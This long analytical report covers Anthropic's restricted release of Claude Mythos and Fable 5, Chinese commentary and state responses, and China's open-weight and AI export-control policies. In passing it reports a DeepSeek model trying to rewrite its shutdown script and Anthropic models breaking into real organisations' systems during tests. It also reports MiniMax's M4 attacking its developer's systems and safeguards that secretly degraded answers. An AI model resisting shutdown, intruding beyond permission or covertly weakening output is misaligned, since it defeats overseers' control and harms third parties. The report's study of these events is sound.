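The timing of Fable 5 is harder to explain. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built strong enough safeguards for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. On 9 June it said its safeguards were ready. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* discusses the cynics' obvious question of why a company would release a version of a model it considered so dangerous.

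The two statements can be partly reconciled. On 2 June Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise. A week later it accepted imprecise ones that sometimes blocked harmless requests, so that it could release the model sooner. Outside groups and the US and British governments had tested these safeguards in the preceding weeks. Even so, Anthropic gave the public the impression that a release was much further away when it was only days away.

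#### Publicity

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the April announcement "fear-based marketing" in an interview cited by Ding. Altman had a reason to play down a competitor's model, and OpenAI restricts its own most capable hacking models in a similar way. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), OpenAI gives unrestricted access only to vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

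The leaked files offer some support for Altman's view. They describe a retreat at an English country house where European chief executives would try unreleased Claude capabilities. Fortune linked the retreat to Anthropic's efforts to win large corporate customers. The Decoder expected both Anthropic and OpenAI to time their biggest releases to suit their planned stock market listings.

Some critics also doubted that Mythos was much of an advance. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport pointed out that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding over 500 exploitable flaws. Mythos scored 83.1% on one cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which he considered solid but incremental progress. He also cited an experiment in which eight existing models found one of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised.

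A reader replying to Newport noted a serious limitation of that experiment. Aisle, the company that ran it, gave the models the faulty piece of code, often with hints, whereas Mythos had to find flaws in whole programs. Aisle itself described its results as an upper bound on what the smaller models could do unaided.

The gap between the two models was much larger than on the benchmark when Anthropic asked them to turn known Firefox flaws into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. One critic cited by Newport objected that the test ran without some common browser protections. This limits what it shows about attacks on real users, but both models took the same test. In its own evaluation, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute found "a step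 up over previous frontier models" but said such abilities were already improving rapidly.

Anthropic probably benefited from the attention, but the advance was real. The company also accepted drawbacks it would have avoided if it had only wanted publicity. Fable 5's safeguards annoyed customers, and Anthropic required business users to let it keep their data for 30 days to detect misuse.

#### Computing capacity

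Anthropic's leaked drafts, which described the model as very expensive to run, are the strongest evidence that capacity mattered. In April, the analyst Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* that Anthropic was already struggling to serve its existing customers.

Some US officials shared this concern. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, the White House rejected a plan to give about 70 more companies access, and officials including AI adviser David Sacks believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who replied, "Compute is not a constraint."

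That denial concerned a modest expansion, so it does not show that Anthropic could have served the general public. When the company released Fable 5 in June, it included the model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks and said it would extend the period "if capacity allows". Capacity was therefore probably one reason for delaying a general release. But capacity does not explain why Anthropic limited the first users to cybersecurity, or why it still restricts hacking abilities now that anyone can buy the same underlying model.

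#### Pricing power

Thompson also argued that restricting Mythos protected Anthropic's prices, because competitors who could not query the model could not use distillation to build a cheaper substitute. Fable 5's safeguards fit this argument, because they send the older model requests that look like distillation. At first they also secretly weakened Fable 5's answers to questions about building advanced AI. After developers complained, Anthropic agreed to tell users whenever this safeguard applied. Anthropic said it blocked distillation because copied models could spread dangerous abilities without safeguards.

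Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors, was among the launch partners, although the terms limited what it could do with the model. Anthropic also cut the price by 60% when it opened access in June. The April price may have been an early premium, or the new model may simply have been cheaper to run. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 cost the same, so Anthropic was not charging extra for the abilities it restricted.

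## How China read the Mythos announcement

Anthropic does not officially offer its models in China, so Chinese readers were even less able than Americans to check the company's 7 April 2026 claims about Claude Mythos. Most of the commentators who wrote about the claims in the following days believed them anyway. Later reactions came from company founders, state newspapers, unnamed officials and, in September, the minister who runs China's civilian intelligence service. These sources differ greatly in how reliably they show what the Chinese government thought.

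### The technology press and analysts

ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated commentary from the week of the announcement, describes the mood as "slightly-grudging esteem", with few writers loudly doubting the model's abilities. The editors of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, chose the pieces and may have missed some sceptics. The respect is still surprising, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports restrictions on chip exports to China, and some Chinese users call Claude the "anti-China AI". But Chinese programmers also like Claude Code, and many use it despite the official ban. Their experience of Anthropic's earlier products probably made the company's new claims easier to believe.

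Chinese commentators drew on the leaks as well as the announcement. Cyber Zen Heart, a popular technology account, cited the leaked draft to argue that Mythos was a new and larger class of model rather than an upgrade. GeekPark, a news site about start-ups, mentioned the leaked Claude Code software and a service outage on the day of the announcement. Its pseudonymous writer portrayed Anthropic as under strain but defended the decision to withhold Mythos. The writer argued that Anthropic had to publicise the threat to make people act on it, but that releasing the model could set off a catastrophe.

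Other writers were more suspicious of Anthropic's motives. Founder Park, a GeekPark publication for entrepreneurs, compared the arrangement to a protection racket. It imagined Amodei warning that evil nations would soon have similar abilities, then offering to protect companies that shared his values, with priority based partly on how much they paid.

The satire led to a serious argument about what would happen if the leading laboratories stopped selling their best models. Entrepreneurs had assumed that these models would always be on sale at a price millions could afford. Without access to them, weaker laboratories could no longer use distillation and would struggle even to learn how the models solved problems. Anthropic partly eased this fear two months later by selling Fable 5, but with safeguards against distillation.

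The account Cyber Zen Heart thought Anthropic was both worried about safety and interested in pricing power. It expected Mythos's launch price to become the standard for the most capable models, but Anthropic cut that price in June. It noted that three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped subscribers from using their accounts with OpenClaw, an outside AI agent tool. It considered the timing tightly choreographed, although the closeness of the dates is weak evidence of a plan.

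Security specialists worried more about what the model could do. X.PIN, a consumer technology outlet, interviewed a researcher under the pseudonym Wen'an, who joked that if Anthropic's technical post was accurate, half the people in internet security should jump in a river. Wen'an said that the published flaws would not let anyone empty a reader's Alipay account, and that the greater danger was that people with no expertise could carry out attacks that had once taken specialists months. Wen'an therefore thought it made sense to let large companies check their systems first.

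No large Chinese company was among Glasswing's announced partners. Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC warned that this would widen the cybersecurity gap between China and the United States. The partners could use Mythos to find flaws, share what they learned and repair their systems, while Chinese security firms had to search unaided. Chinese banks, hospitals, energy companies and government offices all use open-source software and common operating systems in which Mythos had found serious flaws.

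IDC overstated part of this problem, because users in China can also install the fixes that open-source maintainers publish. But they may learn of flaws later than Glasswing's partners, and fixes were slow. Software used mainly in China would probably get no help from Glasswing.

A commentary published on China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries, called the restrictions an escalation of American efforts to contain China. It argued that Mythos would strengthen "global AI technological hegemony" and noted that the American and British governments were among the trusted users. Chinese military researchers had reacted to AlphaGo in a similar way. Anthropic described Glasswing as a way to protect important software, but the list of partners also showed Chinese readers which countries the company trusted.

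### Calls for a Chinese equivalent

By June, prominent people in the Chinese industry were publicly promising or demanding a model like Mythos. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said China must develop its own, according to OODA Loop's *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*. He said Mythos had made finding flaws a hundred times faster and much cheaper. People in the Chinese security industry had been making the nuclear comparison since at least mid-April.

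Zhou also had products to sell. ThreatCluster's *AI Cybersecurity Tools from China's 360 Target Vulnerabilities Amid Rising Attacks* (2026) reported that 360 presented new security tools meant to rival Mythos at a conference in Beijing that month. Sam Altman's complaint about "fear-based marketing" could apply to Zhou as well as to Anthropic.

The response went beyond one company. *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, describes security firms and elite state universities developing AI agents and training specialists for both attack and defence. Jie Tang, a co-founder of the laboratory Z.ai, told Elon Musk on X in June that China would have a model to match Mythos by the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Tang's forecast is the clearest sign that a leading Chinese developer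 saw Mythos as the standard to reach.

### State media and the calls for a slowdown

China's main state outlets include the news agency Xinhua, the broadcaster CCTV and People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. People's Daily controls Global Times, a nationalist tabloid with a more aggressive tone.

Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), published on 31 July, reported a potentially embarrassing disclosure by Anthropic without criticism. It said that three of the company's models, including Mythos 5, had got into the computer systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking abilities. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left them connected. Two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions. The article included Anthropic's statements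 that it had found no evidence of lasting harm and took full responsibility. Xinhua wrote the article in English for foreign readers, so it reveals little about what the Chinese public was told.

Global Times was similarly restrained on 10 September, when it relayed an Axios story about three Anthropic researchers who had warned that AI might escape human control and destroy humanity within the decade. The Global Times report, which Cowhig (2026) translated in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, included the researchers' view that the danger was not yet imminent.

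Two days later, Amodei published an essay proposing a way to slow frontier model development, which Altman and Musk endorsed. Global Times responded with an editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its true aim was "to attempt to curb China's AI development" (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War'*, 14 September 2026).

The newspaper's tone changed within four days. It was willing to report that American researchers feared AI, but it objected when American executives used that fear to argue for limits that might also bind China.

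Global Times repeated the objection on 8 December, after Amodei said that American companies should not pause development unless China joined a global pause. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) quoted a Beijing academic who said such arguments applied "zero-sum logic" to risks that everyone shares. The same article praised Chinese companies for delaying the release of their weights and giving some capabilities only to approved institutions. Global Times therefore accepted that Chinese developers, at least, might have good safety reasons to restrict a powerful model. It also welcomed talks between the two governments on AI risks.

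Xinhua reported calmly on Mythos in July, and the September editorial attacked Amodei's motives for wanting a slowdown. This coverage does not show state media moving from doubt about the model to alarm. A few articles from two outlets also cannot establish a trend for state media as a whole, particularly for television and the Chinese-language press.

### How far state media speak for the government

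Chinese authorities control what state media publish on sensitive subjects, but individual articles can still depart from the official line. *Breaking Beijing's Script* (Parete, 2025) examined coverage of a deadly boat accident in China. Official outlets kept closely to a common message, but a Shanghai outlet published a story suggesting that negligence and ignored safety warnings had contributed to the accident.

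A message is better evidence of policy when many outlets and officials repeat it. In October 2025, China accused the United States of a cyberattack on its National Time Service Center. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Narrates Cyber Victimhood* describes how the official response presented China as the victim of an American empire, while Chinese analysts accused Washington of hypocrisy and called for a "new cyberspace order". Chinese officials and analysts had told a similar story earlier that year about alleged attacks from Taiwan. The known coverage of Mythos does not centre on a comparable accusation.

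A Global Times editorial shows which arguments the authorities are content to see in print, but speeches by leaders and signed articles by ministers are better guides to policy. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping praised openness, called for systems to give early warning of AI risks and respond to emergencies, and said that AI must always remain under human control. His speech contradicts the impression that the September editorial might give on its own, that Beijing regarded AI safety as an American trick.

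Foreign news reports can blur these differences. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) attributed both the warnings and the rejection to "Beijing", although the warnings came from a minister writing under his own name. Khrushchev misread American newspapers in much the same way. Treating Global Times as the government's voice is safer, but an editorial there does not prove that Chinese leaders have ruled out limits on AI.

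### Reported private signals

In May, the New York Times reported that a representative of a Chinese think tank had asked Anthropic for access to Mythos at a closed meeting in Singapore in April. Anthropic refused. The request alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises the report, says the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace hosted the meeting as a "Track 2" dialogue. Such unofficial talks often prepare the way for official ones.

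American officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. This was their inference, and the representative may have acted alone. If Beijing did approve it, the request was some evidence that China lacked a comparable model, because a government that already had one would have had less reason to ask. But China had little to lose by asking, since access would have helped both its defenders and its hackers, and a refusal would support the complaint that the United States was shutting China out.

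The next report of official concern came on 4 August. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that officials in Beijing feared the United States could use Mythos and other American frontier models against China. OODA Loop carried the story in *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) contrasted the reported anxiety with China's public campaign for cheap, open AI.

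The timing makes the August report harder to interpret. Xi and President Trump had discussed AI safeguards in May, and they were due to meet again within weeks. A source who wanted the subject on the agenda would have had reason to stress how worried Beijing was. Readers cannot tell whether the sources had this motive without knowing who they were, so the report is weaker evidence than an official statement, even though it may be more candid.

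### Chen Yixin's article

On 13 September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos as a danger to China in a signed article in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of the country's internet regulator. Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, translates the article's title as a call to build a comprehensive security barrier for AI.

Chen listed six risks. He began with the threat to the political system, warning that hostile groups could use AI to spread rumours cheaply and in large quantities. The second was a "disruptive upgrade" in cyberattack and defence, where he named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He wrote that the two models marked a point at which AI was making it much easier to find software flaws, develop malware and turn both into weapons, creating serious risks for China's critical infrastructure. The other risks included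 espionage, American technology controls and military uses of AI.

Martin (2026) noted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen wrote only that "some countries and organizations" could now find flaws quickly and carry out complex attacks. He also did not discuss China's own hacking operations, which Beijing routinely denies. His view of the technology was close to Western governments' view. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, had warned that frontier models could change cyber operations within months.

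The article appeared one day after Amodei's essay, and a few days after Anthropic described how a Chinese-speaking group used Claude to search for software flaws. Chen was probably not replying to the essay, since a minister's signed article takes time to prepare. He also did not name GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released ten days earlier. The omission suggests he or his staff had chosen the examples before that release.

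Chen was writing in a journal for Chinese officials, and his ministry would probably gain from a larger role in AI security. The US Air Force had a similar interest in the missile gap. Chen had reason to emphasise the threat, but that doesn't mean he invented it. A day later the regulator published new, non-binding guidance on AI risks.

Chen also made use of the fact that Mythos was closed. He criticised foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", called AI an "international public good" and argued that it should help poorer countries catch up. This argument could appeal to any country that Anthropic left out of Glasswing.

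### What the announcement gained and cost

The announcement led Chinese observers to recognize a US lead in AI. Chinese commentators accepted most of Anthropic's claims before they could test them, a think-tank representative asked for the model, and the head of Chinese intelligence used it as an example of what AI could now do. Anthropic won this recognition while keeping the weights, the training methods and the unpatched flaws secret. But Anthropic acted for its own reasons, and recognizing a lead is different from being deterred by it. No public evidence shows that China cancelled or delayed an operation because of Mythos.

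The recognised lead may also have been short. In August the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese AI systems had matched Mythos in some cybersecurity scenarios. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *WSJ Article Claiming China Has Matched Anthropic Is Obvious Nonsense* that this proved little, because a weaker model can do almost anything given enough attempts. His objection is sound, since success in selected scenarios does not show that two models are equally capable. But the Journal's report gave Chinese readers a reason to think that the gap was closing.

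The main downside of the announcement was alarm in China, together with a stated wish to catch up. Zhou wanted a Chinese Mythos, Tang predicted one within months, and officials reportedly feared an American attack. Some of this alarm may benefit both countries, since Chinese hospitals and banks that repair their software become safer from criminals. Repairs that close flaws American agencies were using would also make American intelligence work more difficult.

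It is much less clear that the announcement caused the pursuit that Ding's model predicts. No public record shows that it changed a Chinese laboratory's research schedule. Security tools from 360 are a commercial response, and Z.ai may have already planned to reach the level Tang forecast by then. Moonshot AI released its powerful Kimi K3 model in July but probably started much of the work before April. Chinese laboratories were already trying to catch up with American ones, so their progress after the announcement does not prove that Mythos made them hurry.

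## China's open models and its move toward restriction

In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published the weights, or parameters, of R1, a cheap and capable model that drew worldwide attention to Chinese AI. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Most of their leading American competitors kept their weights secret. By late 2026, however, Chinese officials were keeping closer track of what AI companies sent abroad, and two prominent laboratories had set limits of their own.

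### Why Chinese laboratories published their weights

Open weights helped little-known companies win users. CIW's *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades* describes openness as a way to attract programmers who would otherwise have chosen OpenAI or Anthropic. A foreign company can run a downloaded model on its own computers, without sending data to China or worrying that the supplier will cut it off. Running models this way also suits laboratories short of chips, because the customer provides the computing power.

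Published weights also push prices down. Any hosting company can run an open-weight model, so hosts compete and can't charge much more than their running costs. In late 2025, the Shanghai start-up MiniMax charged 8% as much for its M2 model as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet, Osawa reported in *China's Open-Source Models Challenge Anthropic in AI Coding*. American companies have had to respond. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "aggressive" prices for the company's first premium AI, according to Semafor.

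It is harder to show that Beijing planned this pressure. Jordan, one of four ChinaTalk writers who debated the question in July 2026, saw no coordinated national strategy to undercut American AI companies, though he thought one might be emerging. He pointed out that laboratories such as DeepSeek and Z.ai have no obvious financial reason to make models free, whereas Nvidia sells more chips when models are cheap. He thought the heads of these laboratories believed in openness but still needed money for research.

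Chinese models are popular. The business newspaper Yicai reported, in a headline listed alongside *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026), that weekly use of Chinese models in late November 2026 was nine times that of foreign ones. Chinese models had led for 31 weeks in a row. The ratio depends heavily on which services the compilers count. A count based on marketplaces that offer many companies' models would miss the many customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. A week earlier, Yicai had noted that Chinese companies still had to turn their popularity into profit.

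Open releases may also help with recruitment, since researchers can show outsiders what they have built. In 1940, American physicists cared enough about getting credit for their work that Breit had to protect that credit before they would accept censorship.

The Chinese government gains influence if foreign developers build their products around Chinese models. Semafor describes these models as part of Beijing's pitch to lower-income countries, which may find American products too expensive or too restricted. According to Ma, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The organization could give China a place to promote its technical standards as well as its models.

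Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, also defends openness on safety grounds. In an internal memo described by Cobo (2026), he argued that real safety comes from broad participation and oversight rather than technological barriers. The Next Web explained that, on this reasoning, many independent people will find flaws in a system faster than a small team working in private, and noted that Z.ai benefits commercially from this position. The argument is strongest for flaws that a developer can fix. If a model helps attackers, discovering this after release is too late, because nobody can recall the weights.

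### What published weights reveal

Anyone who downloads a model can test it in private. A foreign intelligence agency can ask it about the agency's own secret systems without the developer seeing the questions, which it could not safely do through a paid interface. Readers had to take many of Anthropic's claims about Mythos on trust in April, but Moonshot let them test K3 for themselves. An open release therefore lets a developer prove a capability, but it also gives that capability to everyone who downloads the model.

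The weights also expose a model's architecture, or how its parts fit together, because software needs this information to run the model. Laboratories often explain the design as well. On its page for M4, its latest model, MiniMax says the model has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them for each token. MiniMax also explains how M4 moves data from scarce high-speed memory to ordinary storage drives to run efficiently on Huawei's chips. Competitors can copy that idea, and American officials can learn from it how Chinese engineers are coping with chip controls.

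Few companies share their training data and code, which many people consider necessary for true "open-source" AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Weights also don't show how much computing power a laboratory has. MiniMax wrote that it used the equivalent of 20% of M4's initial training compute for reinforcement learning, but that percentage doesn't reveal how many chips it used.

A developer can also publish a model's weights without disclosing the results of its tests for dangerous abilities, or whether it has a better unreleased model. ChinaTalk's Irene Zhang thinks a secret model would be easier to hide than the mines and factories of China's early nuclear programme. She argues that one more system would attract little notice because so many Chinese companies are training and using AI.

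### Some companies had already begun to close their models

Some laboratories became less open for commercial reasons before anyone reported government pressure to do so. In spring 2026, MiniMax first offered its M2.7 model only through paid access. It then published the weights, but *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, by Old Zhang's AI Learning, points out that the licence bans commercial use without written permission. Earlier DeepSeek, Qwen and Z.ai models had licences that let anyone use them commercially for free.

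Moonshot allowed commercial use of Kimi K2.5 but required companies with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to prominently label their use of it. Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen 3.6-Plus. So a Chinese company that closes a model may simply want to make money from it.

### Reported limits on researchers and foreign access

The first reported government measures concerned people and companies. In late April 2026, the Chinese government blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up founded in China that makes AI agents. During its review of the deal, it also barred Manus's chief executive and chief researcher from leaving the country, according to Knobloch in *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models*.

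On 26 May, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that Chinese agencies had begun requiring some AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). Officials chose people for their strategic importance rather than their seniority, according to Ground News' *China restricts overseas travel for top AI talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the industry ministry declined to comment. The government has not announced the limits, though they may well be in force.

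Travel limits protect researchers' methods and experience, which outsiders can't extract from a published model. Beijing could therefore let a laboratory publish everything it makes and still want to keep its staff in China.

On 7 July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had held talks in June with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. According to *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026), the talks included models the companies had not yet released. Reuters cited three unnamed people. Two of them said the limits might cover both closed and open models, according to Knobloch's summary. Only one described a proposal to make leaking or stealing AI technology a national security offence. Two thought any limits might apply only to future models. Neither the government nor the companies answered Reuters'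 questions.

Chinese legal experts had discussed a more detailed plan in May, under which developers of simple open models would only have to notify the authorities, while advanced models would go through security reviews. The most capable models would stay private or be available only in China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, so the idea had reached influential people, but the government had not adopted it.

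The ChinaTalk writers drew different conclusions from Xi Jinping's speech at the Shanghai AI conference later in July, in which he praised openness but stressed risk. Aqib thought the speech made continued open releases more likely. Jordan compared it to Xi's 2017 speech at the World Economic Forum. He argued that China went on to use economic pressure against South Korea, Japan and Australia despite the openness Xi had promised there.

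### The October export rules

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Companies could not export the banned technologies and would need a licence to export the restricted ones. The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November. They also introduced a temporary registration requirement that took effect immediately, according to the announcement reprinted in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026).

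The draft was much milder than the July report had suggested. The table shows how the draft would treat a restricted model, based on the ministry's explanation in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026).

| How a company supplies a restricted model abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Access through a website, app or paid interface | No export licence needed |
| A small version that runs on the user's device | No export licence needed |
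| Publishing the weights | Automatic licence |
| Installing the model on computers abroad | Licence needed, but automatic in lower-risk cases such as the company's own cloud |

The ministry would not control technology that companies had already made public. This would exempt the published versions of K3, even though a model with at least 2 trillion parameters could count as restricted, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026).

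The draft also sets thresholds for training compute and for a model's place in world rankings. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post from an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, lists these as 10²⁶ basic arithmetic operations and the global top ten. The draft would also bar a company from exporting a model of any size that it had trained on what the government calls "core data".

According to Yuyuan Tantian, officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading companies. The June talks were therefore probably part of this process. If so, Reuters' sources were right about the talks, but the talks did not produce a general ban on foreign access.

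Under the temporary rule, a company must register before it transfers a listed technology abroad or licenses it for foreign use. The registration must include the recipient, the destination, and the technology's purpose and expected price. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open releases and foreign licensing. In *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, Stan (2026) translated this to say that the companies had "obtained" rights. That wording suggests government approval, but the announcement requires only registration. Registration does mean that officials now learn about such transfers before they happen.

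Yuyuan Tantian contrasted the draft with American policy, which it criticised for treating countries differently depending on their relationship with Washington. The Commerce Ministry said that its rules did not target any country. But the ministry promised extra help with exports to members of the new cooperation organisation, so China would favour some countries too.

### Limits set by DeepSeek and MiniMax

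On 3 December, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it manages severe risks from its models. It now approves online access and the publication of weights separately, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Filters on DeepSeek's servers can block dangerous requests, but people who download the weights run the model without those filters. DeepSeek therefore also tests models with these protections off before publishing their weights, as Zhao (2026) explained in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*.

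About a week earlier, a test by Concordia AI, an outside organisation, had shown that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them.

DeepSeek tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. For each danger, it assigns the model one of three levels:

- **L1:** The model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish it if it passes the usual safety tests.
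- **L2:** The model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must do further analysis and get approval from an internal ethics committee.
- **L3:** The model matches or exceeds the leading closed models. The committee must approve publication, and tests must show a sufficient safety margin.

The levels depend on what other companies have released. If Moonshot published a model with stronger hacking abilities, DeepSeek could move its own model down to L1 for cyberattacks. This makes some sense, because a weaker model adds little danger when anyone can download a stronger one. But it means a release by the least cautious laboratory can loosen DeepSeek's rules.

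Outsiders have little way to check how DeepSeek applies the policy. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's own departments, and invites outside experts only when it sees a need. Liu questioned whether AI companies would keep such voluntary promises when they conflicted with commercial interests.

MiniMax went further by withholding capabilities from a model it had already announced. Ma reports that M4 broke modern encryption schemes that had no publicly known breaks. It also found serious new flaws in open-source software and attacked MiniMax's own systems, which led the company to strengthen them. MiniMax left some of M4's capabilities out of the general release and said it would offer them to a few approved research institutions in China.

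MiniMax's approach resembles Anthropic's partial disclosure of Mythos, since both companies advertised dangerous abilities that most customers could not use. But Anthropic wanted its first partners to repair widely used software, whereas MiniMax described its chosen users only as domestic research institutions. A developer can also withhold an ability more reliably while it keeps the model's weights private, because people who download the weights may be able to restore a suppressed ability by training the model further.

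The following table separates measures in force in early December 2026 from those that officials or experts had only discussed.

| Measure | Who disclosed it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Travel approval for leading AI specialists | Unnamed sources | Reportedly in force, but never announced |
| Security reviews and private release for the most capable open models | Legal experts | Proposal |
| A national security offence for leaking or stealing AI technology | One unnamed source | Discussed |
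| Registration before exporting listed technologies | Two ministries | In force since 16 October |
| Export bans and licences for 23 AI technologies | Two ministries | Draft |
| Stricter tests before publishing weights | DeepSeek | Company policy |
| Withholding some of M4's abilities | MiniMax | In effect for the general release |

### Three scenarios for a Chinese Mythos

In July, ChinaTalk published three fictional accounts of what might happen when a Chinese laboratory builds a model as capable as Mythos. In each, Z.ai makes the model and calls it GLM 6.

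In the first scenario, Z.ai publishes the weights as usual, and security specialists discover a few days later that the model can find unknown software flaws. Foreign companies rush to use it because it is cheap. The Chinese government can't recall the weights, so it tightens its checks on later models.

In the second, Z.ai and the Cyberspace Administration give the model to ministries and important state companies first. These users repair their own systems, while Chinese intelligence looks for flaws to exploit abroad. Officials then delay wider access because none of them wants the blame if something goes wrong. Z.ai eventually sells access to the full model and publishes the weights of a weakened version.

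In the third, the state keeps the full model for itself. Z.ai releases a weakened version to the public, while government hackers use the full version against countries with poor defences. Foreigners hear rumours but have no proof that the model exists.

The four writers gave each scenario a probability. The last row is a simple average of their estimates.

| Writer | Open release | Restricted access | Secret state use |
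|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

Jordan doubted that Xi would give away a powerful cyberweapon for good publicity. He also thought earlier crackdowns on technology companies had taught Xi not to rely on the state for breakthroughs, so he considered full state control unlikely. Aqib gave open release a higher probability because Z.ai and Moonshot had recently published GLM-5.2 and K3 without visible government scrutiny. Lily thought Chinese leaders wanted the productivity gains from AI too much to withhold a model indefinitely. She also noted that the experts best placed to advise the government had their own interests in the AI race.

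Zhang was the only writer to consider secret use the most likely outcome. She pointed to China's history of hidden strategic projects, including its nuclear weapons programme and the secret cities it built in remote regions under Mao. She expected staffing to be the main difficulty. China has few leading AI researchers, they know one another, and many have lived abroad. If several stopped publishing, their colleagues might notice, as Flerov did when American physicists stopped.

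Restricted access looks closest to what happened with M4, although nobody has shown that M4 matches Mythos. MiniMax itself announced the restrictions, whereas in the scenario the Cyberspace Administration launches the programme and gives ministries access first. The government's published rules also came from different ministries and concern exports, so they don't stop a laboratory from releasing a dangerous model within China.

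Events also fit parts of the open-release scenario, since the October draft would give automatic licences to companies that publish weights. But in that scenario Beijing tightens its controls only after a dangerous release, whereas officials actually proposed new controls before any Chinese laboratory was known to have matched Mythos.

Public evidence can't rule out secret state use, because a successful secret programme would leave little to find. The general release of M4 isn't evidence against it either, since the public would also get a weaker version if the state were secretly using a stronger one. Global Times did not name the research institutions that will receive M4's withheld abilities, so outsiders can't tell how closely they work with the Chinese military or intelligence services.

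### Prudence or protection of a national asset

Chinese officials present the controls as a safety measure. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the government wanted to stop technology from spreading improperly or escaping control. Some of the proposed controls support this explanation. The ministries want to ban exports of AI that writes and modifies malicious code, and to restrict exports of AI that helps find software flaws. These abilities are close to those that made Mythos alarming. China also has good reason to worry about attacks on its own systems. ChinaTalk's writers considered its state companies' cybersecurity notoriously poor.

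Other measures look more like protection of a valuable industry. Blocking the sale of Manus kept a promising company out of American ownership, and travel limits make it harder for foreign competitors to recruit Chinese researchers. The October draft also covers chip design and 12 solar technologies, which don't raise concerns about loss of human control. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said that China now exports technology as well as importing it, and must keep its core technologies from leaving the country. The Commerce Ministry spokesperson said that officials would remove technologies from the list when those technologies were no longer advanced.

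The global top-ten threshold could support either reading, because it protects China's best models, but the most capable models are also likely to be the most dangerous. DeepSeek similarly compares its models with others to judge how much danger a release would add.

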